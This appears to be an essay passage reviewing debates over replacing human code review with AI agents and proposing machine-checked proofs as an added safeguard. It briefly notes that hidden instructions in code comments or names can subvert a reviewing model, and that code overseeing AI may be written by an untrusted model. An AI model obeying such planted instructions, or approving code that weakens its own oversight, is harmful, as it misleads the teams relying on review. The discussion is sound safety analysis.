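*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that quality control no longer needs human review, and that agents can serve every stated goal of review more cheaply, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team. Monperrus also argues that people tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, which gives a false sense of safety, and that their capacity doesn't grow with the volume of code. As agents improve, fewer bugs remain that only a person would catch, while a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus believes that human review already costs more than it is worth for most changes, but presents no new data.

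Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that people are still needed, because people had caught real bugs in CRBugBench that the best agent missed. They recommend scaling both human and automated review to the complexity of the change. How much human reviewers add is uncertain, but Monperrus would need to show that it has become too little to matter.

Evidence that people comment less as volume rises supports the point about careless approval, but that point is also an argument for giving reviewers fewer changes and more time. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but their results vary between repeated runs.

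Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve a faulty change, and proposes using several agents, possibly built on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree. An objection from any agent would then stop the change, but a defect that they all miss would still get through. A model that reviews code may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. To address this, Monperrus proposes that models specialised in security sign off on the code's security. They may catch more vulnerabilities, but their approval would not cover faults unrelated to security, such as a wrong dose. Monperrus also concedes that a hostile author can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a comment or a name, and that no complete defence exists. This problem is especially serious for code that oversees AI systems, because the author may be a model that people do not yet know they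 can trust.

The two papers disagree less about dangerous software. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. In practice, they disagree about ordinary changes and who decides which changes are ordinary. That decision can be difficult, as with Anthropic's one-line change, which looked ordinary until an agent examined it.

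In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) would also keep people at key decisions, partly to preserve accountability. But making someone accountable does not make that person an effective safeguard. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of AI agents in a biology laboratory, warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent. They argue that overseers need to understand the system, see what it does, control it and be able to step in before harm occurs. A code reviewer therefore needs enough time to read the change, access to the tests and the agent's records, and the authority to block a release.

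### Machine-checked proof as the added safeguard

Money for a second check could also fund formal verification. A person or a model writes a mathematical proof that code has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every possible input. For the Therac-25, the property could be that the beam never switches on unless the program has just checked the turntable. An attempt to prove this would have failed, because the 256th pass is a counterexample.

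A proof checker doesn't get tired or expect code to be correct, so its misses should overlap little with a reader's. But the property it checks may be wrong or incomplete, and the proof usually assumes that parts such as the hardware work correctly. If the person writing a specification forgets a case, as some of Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot the 180-degree angle, faulty code could pass the check.

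Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, completed in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. AI is reducing that effort, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaProof Code, a system for verifying complex software. Both safety standards already allow for proof. A supplement to DO-178C lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests, and IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof at its highest safety level. In this respect, a model that writes proofs is easier to fit into existing rules than one that writes reviews, because a proof checker verifies its output.

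The training error at Anthropic shows what each safeguard can do. The required property is that the training signal does not depend on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research suggests testing this by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the signal changes. A proof could go further and show that text in the reasoning field never reaches the code that computes the signal. But Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's models sometimes do part of their reasoning in the answer itself. Training would then act on some of the reasoning even though the proof was valid. Someone would have to understand the purpose of the rule to see that the property was too narrow.

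When a team can state a danger precisely, proof is a stronger safeguard than another person reading the code. Human reviewers can then better spend their time on the stated properties and assumptions, which are often much shorter than the code, and on the parts of the system that no proof covers.
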